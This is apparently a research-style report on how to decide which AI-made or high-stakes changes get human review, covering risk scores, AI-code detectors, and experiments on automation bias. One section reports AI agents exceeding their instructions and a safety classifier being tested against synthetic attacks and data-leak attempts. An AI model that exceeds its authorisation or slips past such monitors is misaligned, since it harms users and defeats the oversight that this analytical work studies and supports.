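A consequence gate can partly solve this problem by counting cumulative totals. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that software should predict an agent's use of money and other resources and intervene before its budget runs out, because by then the damage may be irreversible. Suppose a correct refund averages $50 and the faulty program pays $70. If a person reviews the program's work each time it has paid out $10,000, the first review comes after 143 refunds and $2,860 in overpayments. When the program works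 properly, the same limit requires a review every 200 refunds. A higher limit would save reviewers' time but let a larger loss build up before each review.

To apply such a limit, the company must know which component made each payment, so it still needs to record component type. It must also choose which payments to count together. If 50 agents run on the same faulty model and each has its own $10,000 limit, together they could overpay $143,000 before the last of them reaches its first review. A limit on the model's total payments would stop them much sooner.

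The other remedy is to review the component itself before release, after each update and at intervals in between. If a component gets every refund wrong and a reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing each error, five checks will miss the fault only about 1% of the time. If only one refund in 50 is wrong, 100 checks will find an error about 70% of the time. Both figures assume the reviewer's chance of noticing an error is independent from one check to the next. A reviewer whose misunderstanding of the refund policy matches the component's error will miss the fault however many refunds they examine.

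In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) give a further reason to treat repeated errors separately. They studied which parts of an assessment to send to a person after a language model has scored every part, using peer reviews of scientific papers as the example. If the model is too generous by the same amount every time, the prediction can be adjusted to account for that, and human scores add little. Human scores matter most where people's judgements vary in ways that the model doesn't predict and that affect the final decision. Similarly, correcting the program once to fix a constant $20 overpayment costs less than having a person check every refund. Because a model's errors can be linked across cases, Tan and colleagues also recommend fully reviewing a random sample of cases.

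Consequence also matters when a team tests a component. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied how to allocate a limited number of trials when testing an AI agent whose failures are rare and unequal in importance. With 50 trials, a method that favoured high-impact scenarios found 86% of the failures, weighted by impact, that a perfectly informed tester could have found, compared with 25% when the trials were spread evenly. The advantage shrank as the number of trials approached the number available. A company can therefore choose which component to test by type, then test it hardest on its most consequential tasks.

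### How the gate changes the reviewer

The examples mostly used a fixed detection rate of 0.6. In practice, the rate depends partly on the gate, because the gate determines how many items reviewers see and how often those items are wrong.

A reviewer with more items has less time for each and gets more tired. Suppose the company reviews only its 50 high-stakes changes, which averts $96,000 of harm a day. A cautious manager then adds the 570 low-stakes AI changes to the same queue. If the detection rate for all changes falls from 0.6 to 0.15, the reviews avert only $25,710 a day. The extra checks cost the company about $70,000 a day, even though each would have averted a little harm by itself.

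The base rate of errors can also affect detection. The 50 high-stakes changes contain an average of 1.6 errors a day, so about 97% of what reviewers see is correct. If AI and engineers both became ten times as reliable, reviewers would see an error roughly once every six days. Alert fatigue could then set in, though experiments would have to measure how much detection falls. A fall in p could therefore lower d too, and the value of review would then fall faster than p alone would suggest.

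This gives the type gate a second possible advantage. Items from an unreliable component are more likely to be wrong, and finding errors more often may keep reviewers alert. In the first example, however, the random draw of AI-made changes would do as well as reviewing high-stakes changes only if the detection rate for high-stakes changes fell to about 8% while the rate for AI-made changes stayed at 60%.

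Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a gate that accounts for fatigue. In their simulation, a person's accuracy rises and then falls as they judge more cases in a session. On one set of images, it starts between 70% and 90%, peaks between 80% and 100%, and can fall towards 40% to 50%. Each case the gate sends to a person therefore affects how well they will judge the next one. Across four image collections, a gate that tracked this workload produced more accurate decisions than gates that ignored it, whatever share of the cases people handled.

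The reviewers were simulated, with fatigue curves drawn from psychological research, so the result shows what a company could gain if real reviewers tire in the same way. Fatigue in the model depends only on the number of cases reviewed, which leaves out any effect of the base rate of errors. A reviewer who sees 100 correct items tires as much as one who sees 50 correct and 50 wrong.

A company can measure its detection rate by planting known errors among the items under review, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Planted errors also raise the base rate, so they may improve detection as well as measure it. The same framework calls for a maximum load per reviewer at each risk level. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers.

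### Learning which cases to hand over

Machine learning researchers have studied a related problem called *learning to defer*. They train a system to decide which cases an AI model should handle and which it should pass to a person. That person usually makes the decision from scratch, whereas a reviewer checks an existing one, but human time is limited in both cases.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) gives an early version of this arithmetic, using photographs of the eye that can reveal damage from diabetes. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. But the algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images and many on a small group of others. Giving it the images it handled well and dividing the doctors' effort among the rest reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Some of the gain came from having several doctors look at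 the harder images.

A type gate that relies on a component's average error rate misses large differences between cases. Raghu and colleagues ranked images by the difference between the expected human error and the expected algorithmic error. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) later proved that, for a given model, the best policy decides each case by applying a threshold to this difference.

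The simple formula leaves out the cost of reviewers blocking correct changes. Suppose they block 2% of correct changes, at a cost of $500 each time. For an AI-made change with a 4% error rate, this adds an expected cost of 0.96 × 0.02 × $500 = $9.60. That cancels most of the $12 gained from reviewing a low-stakes change but hardly affects the $2,400 gained from reviewing a high-stakes one.

Lykouris and Weng (2024) later added queues in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. Their rule sends a post to a person if review would prevent more harm than it would cause by delaying other posts. The cost c therefore rises with the length of the queue, and a fixed threshold will send too few posts to review on quiet days and too many on busy ones. They also reserve one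 place in the queue for a post reviewed mainly for what the system would learn from it.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models that answer questions. The model answers each question 20 times, and the system measures confidence by how much the answers agree. The main experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to an expert review, and 0.03 per round to each question waiting in the queue. With these values, a review is worthwhile only if the answer has at least about a 31% chance of being wrong, and this threshold rises as the queue grows.

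The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be correct, a system that relies on the average error rate so far may stop sending such answers to experts and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the highest error rate consistent with the evidence until enough reviews have come in.

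Their tests also show that a model's own confidence can be a poor guide to p. On a set of medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers to a question agreed. A system that treated the confidence scores as accurate incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best method that learned from reviews.

These models make strong assumptions. Lykouris and Weng, and Saketos and colleagues, assume that the human reviewer is always right, so d is effectively 1. Saketos and colleagues also assign the same cost to every wrong answer. Their system therefore sorts answers by p alone, like a type gate that divides one component's work into finer categories. A company whose errors cost anywhere from $500 to $100,000 would have to add L to the system.

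*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods in this field, including those that handle workload limits, learn their rule from past cases with known answers and recorded expert decisions. A company has no such record for an agent it has just installed, which is when it knows least about p.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

An agent could also decide for itself when to defer to a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a two-player game. At each step, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers to a person ("ask"). At the same time, the person either lets the action through ("trust") or examines it ("oversee"). The person can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

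In the main version, both players receive the same reward. They lose points for an unsafe action and smaller amounts for asking and overseeing. In one simulation, they lose 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, and we ignore any detour it causes, asking and overseeing raise the expected reward whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.4%. The agent now makes the same comparison of p × L × d with c.

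Overman and Bayati prove three results:

- If the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking in some situation, the person does not lose by it. This requires the players' incentives to fit together in a particular way, and the person must not benefit merely from being asked. A shared reward meets both conditions.
- With a shared reward, and provided that some completely safe way of working exists, there is one that uses the least oversight. Neither player can then reduce the cost of oversight by changing strategy alone while keeping the work safe.
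- If each correction costs only a little in performance on the task, the total loss also has a limit.

They then trained two copies of a language model on office and household tasks with hidden risks, such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. One copy played the agent and the other played the person. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The copy playing the person chose to oversee at almost the same rates.

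That is close to an ideal consequence gate, but the experiment simplified the problem in several ways. The researchers had marked each situation as safe or risky and assigned the risky ones a probability and severity of harm, which determined the rewards during training. Asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm, so the detection rate was 1. No human took part, so fatigue and misplaced trust could not affect the result.

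The guarantees also require the agent to share the person's interests and be able to recognise when it risks doing harm. An agent that underestimates the risk will choose to play, and in this model nobody can then intervene. Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, in a small, trusted piece of software that blocks forbidden actions. The booking company could follow this advice by letting its agent request more reviews than the gate requires, but never fewer.

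## How reliably origin and consequence can be rated in advance

The calculations for the booking company were based on the assumption that it knew which changes AI had made and which could do serious harm. In practice, a person or a tool has to label each change before it goes live. In software, records of origin are incomplete, even though origin looks easier to label than harm because it is a fact about the past and harm has to be forecast. Scores that forecast trouble do considerably better than chance.

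### Labels from tools and authors

The most dependable label is one that software adds automatically, as when an agent submits a change from its own account. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats such accounts, and the lines that tools like Claude Code append to a *commit* (a saved change to the code), as a lower bound on AI use. An engineer who accepts an AI suggestion while typing may leave neither trace, and combining several commits into one can erase the appended lines.

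Some projects tell their agents not to label their work as AI-generated. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) surveys the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting AI and 3.5% require it. The rules for *pull requests*, the proposals that maintainers review before accepting code, require disclosure more often than they prohibit it (just under 6% versus 1.9%).

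Otherwise the label depends on the author's disclosure. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 48.8% of the AI policies in popular open-source projects require contributors to disclose AI use, and 46.6% give no guidance. Many maintainers want this information to decide how closely to review a contribution, which is the same reason a company might adopt a type gate. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes one project's warning that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply".

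Few pull requests include an AI disclosure, even when projects ask for one. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, found that all eight mainstream Python projects they examined request AI disclosure in their pull-request forms. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from January to September 2026 included one. The true share of AI-assisted pull requests in those projects is unknown, but 4.56% seems unlikely to be close, because 715 of 917 respondents to the same researchers' survey of people who work on quantum software said they used AI for quantum tasks.

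Whether a commit credits AI seems to depend as much on the tool as on the author. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) collected 14,300 commits by searching for AI-related keywords. Only 29.5% explicitly credited AI, but the rate was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for GitHub Copilot. Some of that gap may come from software that adds the credit automatically. The sample excludes commits that never mention AI, so the figures don't measure how much AI use goes unlabelled altogether.

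### What counts as AI-assisted

Suppose an engineer at the booking company asks a model for a date filter, rewrites half of it and submits the result. The account record lists the change as human-made. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project that uses three categories: code AI wrote and a person checked, code AI drafted and a person significantly modified, and code a person led with AI suggestions or no AI help. The date filter probably belongs in the second category, but the engineer has to decide what "significant" means. The third category combines work that had a little AI help with work that had none.

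A stricter definition counts any AI contribution. It leaves less room for argument, but it will send most of the company's code to review once most engineers use an assistant.

Authors also have a reason to choose the label that brings less review, because they have to wait for any extra review. Kraishan found that commits with explicit AI credit drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than other commits, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

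Concern for reputation may deter programmers from disclosing AI use less than it once did. An earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated programmers as less competent when a label said they had used AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports no such effect in an experiment large enough to detect one of that size. Some reviewers may have overlooked the label, since only 28 of 238 written comments on labelled code mentioned AI. Even if colleagues no longer think less of AI users, a mandatory second approval still takes up the author's time. Neither experiment shows how often authors would omit the label if it brought a day's delay.

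The Terraform project, which develops a tool for managing computer infrastructure, gives people who submit work through an agent a reason to disclose this rather than hide it. It asks them to say so in the title "for expedited processing".

Missing labels also make the remaining ones less informative. In the first example from the booking company, the error rate was 4% for 600 AI-made changes and 2% for 400 human-made changes. If authors labelled only 30% of the AI-made changes, the unlabelled group would contain 420 AI-made and 400 human-made changes, with an error rate of about 3%. The label would then distinguish a 4% risk from a 3% risk instead of a 2% risk.

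### Detecting AI-written code

A company could try to find unlabelled AI code with a detector. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built one from two versions of a small language model, one trained on AI-written code and the other on human-written code. The detector compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each fragment of a file. When set to flag 1% of human files by mistake, it found about 48% of files containing AI code. At those rates, it would find about 290 of the 600 AI-made changes in the booking company's day and wrongly flag four of the 400 human ones.

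The false-alarm rate stayed low outside the laboratory. Versions of the detector flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, when few programmers had AI assistants. However, they missed AI code most often when a model had completed or filled gaps in a person's file, which is how many engineers use an assistant. On a separate collection of files that people and AI had written together, the best version detected 19% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

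Much of the signal also comes from comments, the explanatory notes in the code. When Xu and colleagues left comments out of the analysis, one version's detection rate fell from 47% to 21%. Comments are easy to edit, so a detector that relies on them is a weak check on authors who have a reason to hide their AI use.

Detectors of AI-written code also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of code. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles and tested them on other code. They measured performance by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives human and AI code equal weight. The average was 0.63 on familiar languages and puzzles, but 0.20 on research code and general software in the same languages. Random guessing scored about 0.46 on the test as a whole.

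Their best detector for mixed authorship was rather better at identifying AI involvement. It classified only 2% of hybrid code as purely human, although it labelled 58% as purely AI. But it also put 23% of human-written code in one of the AI categories, which would send many engineers' changes to unnecessary review. Many of the hybrid programs were human code that a model had rewritten throughout. *Droid* (2025) reports that detection gets harder as more of the original human code remains, which helps explain why Xu and colleagues had so much trouble detecting short AI insertions.

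Detectors could help an auditor estimate how much AI code a department produces. They are too unreliable to use for deciding which individual changes skip review, especially if the review rule gives authors a reason to avoid detection.

### Why experts disagree about severity

Allocating review by consequence doesn't require knowing who wrote a component, but someone has to rate the harm. Medicine has tried to do this for decades with drug interactions, in which one drug changes the effect of another. Hospitals usually buy a database of known interactions, and their prescribing software raises an alert when an order matches an entry.

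Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, found little overlap between the interactions that different databases listed as clinically significant. Local experts also often disagreed, depending on their specialty and role. The US Veterans Administration used two severity levels, "critical" and "significant", while the vendor First DataBank used three, and the clinicians who saw the alerts often found the boundaries between levels unclear.

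The researchers reviewed twenty years of literature and consulted a panel from hospitals, database vendors, a regulator and a pharmacists' association. The panel settled on five criteria:

- **Severity:** how likely the interaction is to kill or injure, and whether acting on the warning would prevent the harm.
- **Probability:** how likely the reaction is, given the dose, timing and route of each drug.
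- **Clinical implications:** how much work it takes to manage the interaction, and whether clinicians already know how.
- **Patient characteristics:** age, other illnesses, other medicines and habits such as drinking.
- **Evidence:** how much research supports the interaction, and how good it is.

In the review formula's terms, the first criterion alone combines the size of the loss with the chance of preventing it. Two experts could agree on every fact about a drug pair and still rate it differently because they weighted those elements differently. One panellist argued that an interaction should count as more severe when a safer alternative is readily available, since there is then less reason to accept the risk. On that view, a new, safer medicine could raise the severity rating of an older combination even if the combination's effects on patients had not changed.

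The right rating for a drug interaction can also depend on the patient's circumstances. Some antibiotics are poorly absorbed when taken at the same time as certain minerals, but nurses can prevent this by separating the doses. An alert about the pair is therefore useful only if the doses are scheduled together. Database vendors usually cannot see the dosing schedule, the laboratory results or the patient's history, so they rate the pair for a generic patient. Specialists can rate interactions for their own kind of ward, as a Dutch intensive-care panel did.

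Software that checks each new order against a patient's current medicines will not catch dangers that come from stopping a drug. For example, if a patient takes clonidine and propranolol, their blood pressure may rise when they stop the clonidine.

In *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts*, Riedmann, Jung and colleagues (2011) used 33 articles and interviews with five experts to identify 20 factors that could change an alert's priority. Severity was the most discussed factor and the most disputed, with 12 passages in the articles in favour of using it to set priorities and six against. Another factor was the prescriber's experience, so that a senior physician might see fewer alerts than a trainee. Using this factor makes a gate designed around consequences depend on the type of component as well. It was also disputed, with ten passages in favour and two against.

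### Scoring the risk of a code change

Software companies can check their ratings against a record of what later went wrong. Meta has published the most detailed results, for a model called the Diff Risk Score, which estimates the chance that a proposed code change (a "diff" at Meta) will cause a serious incident. Meta wanted the score for busy periods such as Black Friday, when it restricts changes to its live systems (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*).

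Meta had earlier asked experts to list the risky parts of the code and froze every change that touched them. The lists needed constant updating, and the freezes also blocked harmless edits, such as a new comment in a sensitive file. The company replaced the lists with a statistical model based on the size of the change, the complexity of the files, their past incidents, whether a critical service uses them, and the author's experience. The model uses information about both consequence and origin.

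Abreu and colleagues trained language models on past changes and tested them on about 181,000 later ones, 305 of which had caused serious incidents. The table shows the share of those 305 that each method would have held back.

| Changes held back | Random choice | Statistical model in use | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

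At the 5% setting, the best model catches about five times as many incidents as chance would, but it still misses nearly three-quarters of them. It would hold back roughly 9,000 changes, of which about 80 had caused an incident, so more than 99% of the changes reviewers saw would have caused none. The model did almost as well on changes from a second part of the company, which it had not trained on, catching 21.9% of 160 incidents at the same setting. Later versions may be better. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of the harmful ones as an example of how the score works.

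These tests evaluate the label on the assumption that holding a change back for review is enough, but a reviewer would still have to find the fault.

The score also reflects the likelihood of a serious incident much more than the harm it would do. Meta counts an event as a serious incident if, for example, it affects core functions without a workaround or raises important privacy or billing problems. The model's training treats all incidents above that threshold alike. A change with a 2% chance of breaking a page for an hour could therefore outrank one with a 1% chance of leaking customers' passport numbers. The booking company would have to multiply such a score by an estimate of the loss before using it in the formula for the value of a review.

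*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar effort at Amazon's Prime Video, which wanted an alternative to stopping all releases during live events. The model rates risk from the code change alone, without using information about who wrote it. It caught an average of 83% of risky changes across two datasets. Code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines added or deleted, so a company that reviews only large changes may be reviewing the wrong ones.

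Meta has also tested the effect of showing people the score. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and randomly selected about half to receive an extra recommended reviewer and a warning, which authors could bypass. Reviewers left 6% more comments on those changes than on the other half, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. The final version fell below the high-risk threshold for 9.56% more changes, while processing took only 0.45% longer.

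The researchers call these measures proxies for better review. A lower score is encouraging, but authors who can see a change's score may learn to lower it without making the change safer. A count of later incidents in the two groups would be stronger evidence.

### Rating an agent's next action

An AI agent may take hundreds of small actions in an hour, so software has to rate most of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use a second AI model, a *classifier*, to approve or block each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions.

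| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff's agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday work but also the least certain, because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

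In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. A request to tidy up a proposed change, for instance, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. A gate for agents must therefore rate permission as well as consequence, and permission seems harder to rate.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested the classifier against synthetic attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Part of that result comes from attacks Apollo had already shared with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement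 seems to extend beyond the shared examples. But Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in ordinary use.

A command's consequences are often hard to predict from its wording. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine for the booking company's agent, but the same upload to a public site could expose passwords and customer data. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, a maker of coding software. Whether a command to run a script is safe depends on what the script contains, so their classifier can open the file first.

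Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that the policy was too vague and tightened it. A company can use this test before it has agreed on the right answers, although a classifier that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong.

Individually harmless steps can also add up to a leak. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a spreadsheet, saves the spreadsheet in a shared folder, and later makes the folder public so that a designer can fetch a logo. Each step is routine, and the last one mentions no customer data. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action and has access to the agent's earlier commands in the session, which helps when the steps occur together. If three agents took the steps on different days, a gate would have to track where the data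 had gone.

### Measuring novelty

Hospital laboratories use a simple measure of novelty when they release test results automatically. Software compares each result with set limits and, for many tests, with the patient's previous result. If nothing looks unusual, the result goes straight to the doctor. If a patient's potassium was 4.1 yesterday and is 6.5 today, the software holds the result for a person to review. The patient may have become seriously ill, but damaged blood cells may also have leaked potassium into the sample, or someone may have mislabeled the tube.

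This comparison, known as a *delta check*, needs no estimate of what a wrong result would lead to, but it does need an earlier result, which a new patient may not have. It also misses mix-ups between patients with similar values, and it holds correct results from patients whose treatment is meant to change the value quickly. A wider limit releases more results but lets more mix-ups through.

Meta applies a comparable rule to components. Adams and colleagues describe a system that lets some automated changes go live without human review. Many come from *runbooks*, standing instructions for an AI agent to make one kind of change. To qualify, a runbook must have produced a minimum number of changes, with no incidents in the past 60 days and few reversals or rejections. Established runbooks can skip human review for changes in the safest 50% by risk score, while others are limited to the safest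 20%. The default limit for engineers' own changes is stricter, at 5%.

Changes that went through the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, which suggests the filters are good at finding safe changes. But Meta did not assign changes at random, so the comparison cannot show what human review would have added.

A track record is also evidence only about the kind of work that produced it. A runbook's record of safely deleting unused code 1,000 times is weak evidence of how it would behave if somebody rewrote its instructions.

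### Checking what the gate lets through

Suppose a laboratory processes 10,000 results, releases 9,000 automatically and holds 1,000 for review. Staff find 40 errors in the held results, but the laboratory cannot tell from those how many errors were in the results it released. To estimate that number, it can check 300 randomly chosen released results as carefully as the held ones.

If all 300 checked results are correct, the error rate among released results is probably below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so statisticians call 1% an upper 95% bound. When every checked result is correct, the bound is roughly three divided by the number checked, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 correct results.

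A bound of 1% still allows up to 90 errors in 9,000 results, more than twice the 40 that the gate caught. The laboratory would know that released results are usually right, but not whether the gate catches most of the wrong ones.

Rare disasters are even harder to find this way. At the 5% setting, Meta's best model would have let through about 225 incident-causing changes among about 172,000. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about two times in three. A company learns more about such events by tracing each incident back to the change that caused it and checking how the gate had rated that change. Meta's records allow this, but it works only for harm that somebody eventually notices.

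Sampling is more informative about the labels themselves. In the earlier example, the booking company's gate sent 50 high-stakes changes to review and let 950 others through without it. If an engineer re-rates a random 300 of the 950 and finds no high-stakes changes, the gate has probably missed fewer than ten. It would then be catching at least 50 of about 60, or 84%, far above the 14% it needs to outperform reviewing AI-made changes at random.

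Both calculations assume that the person checking makes no mistakes. If checkers notice only 60% of errors, 300 apparently clean items give an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.7% instead of 1%. The sample must also be random. A company may want extra checks on items that narrowly missed the cutoff for review, but it should count those separately because they are more likely to be wrong.

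## Experiments on people who check machine output

The booking company's figures mostly assumed that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see. Experiments can measure this rate because the researchers know in advance which items are wrong. They usually show people machine advice that contains deliberate errors and count how often people correct them. Many reviewers in these experiments caught far fewer than 60% of the errors.

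### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

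| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists corrected about one in five wrong suggestions. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger. The very experienced radiologists did better but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

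These percentages are a poor guide to clinical practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated and was wrong far more often than the systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The radiologists also saw a suggestion every time, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged on their own.

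*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in Spain in which 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, but in some consultations, chosen at random, the doctor could not see the suggestions. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it proposed the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it.

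Much of the agreement with a wrong machine may therefore come from cases that mislead both people and software. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the suggestions added. Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, up from 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately hard and the doctors could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant more useful than it would be in an ordinary surgery. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

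Experience may protect people better on some tasks than on others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans the AI had wrongly marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

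### Missing what the software missed

Reviewers also make errors of omission, when the software raises no warning. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from England's breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, then six weeks later judged the same 60 with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas.

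The researchers chose 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when working unaided, but the same readers found 39% when they could see what the AI had flagged.

False alarms had the opposite effect. In another 14 cases the AI had marked a healthy breast as suspicious, and the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the AI. Only two did with it, although it had put three marks on the images. Each mark had a score of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers.

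An eye-tracking camera recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers that the AI missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47 without the AI. This drop is small compared with the fall in detection, so a less active search may explain only part of it.

The study was small, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in practice. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the study tested a single product and that the readers had little experience of working with AI. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so something else that changed between the rounds could have affected the results. But the main finding fits earlier work on computer prompts. *The message matters* summarises that work as showing that readers miss fewer cancers when a prompt is right, but that when the software fails to mark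 a cancer, they miss it more often than they would without the software.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), however, found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Whether AI helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose correct prompts raise detection by five percentage points, and a missing prompt lowers it by 32 points, as in the English experiment. The software then improves detection overall if it misses fewer than about 14% of cancers.

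### Training and nudges

An organisation might try to solve the problem by teaching people how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

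Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed set contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the doctors lost nothing on the other three, they lost an average of about 28 points on each flawed one.

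The trial shows that trained doctors can still be vulnerable to bad advice. As Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group that worked without advice. Correct recommendations probably raised the scores of the doctors who received them, so part of the gap may reflect that help rather than harm from bad advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases each, this time with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also received a *nudge*, a prompt meant to steer people's behaviour without restricting their choices. It showed them ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red,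 amber or green light. The researchers calculated the ratings and lights from evaluations by three other language models. Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the coloured light. The figure only reminds doctors that the model can be wrong, while the light indicates which answers are likely to be wrong. The light is therefore a second check by machines, and it also directs doctors' attention within the review. It can only help when the other models notice the mistake. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, and other models may be less likely to notice mistakes that language models tend to share.

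For the booking company, the equivalent would be a second model that marks the doubtful lines in a change before an engineer reads it. The engineer would then search the marked lines more carefully but, judging by the mammography experiment, might search the unmarked lines less carefully.

### One dangerous command among many

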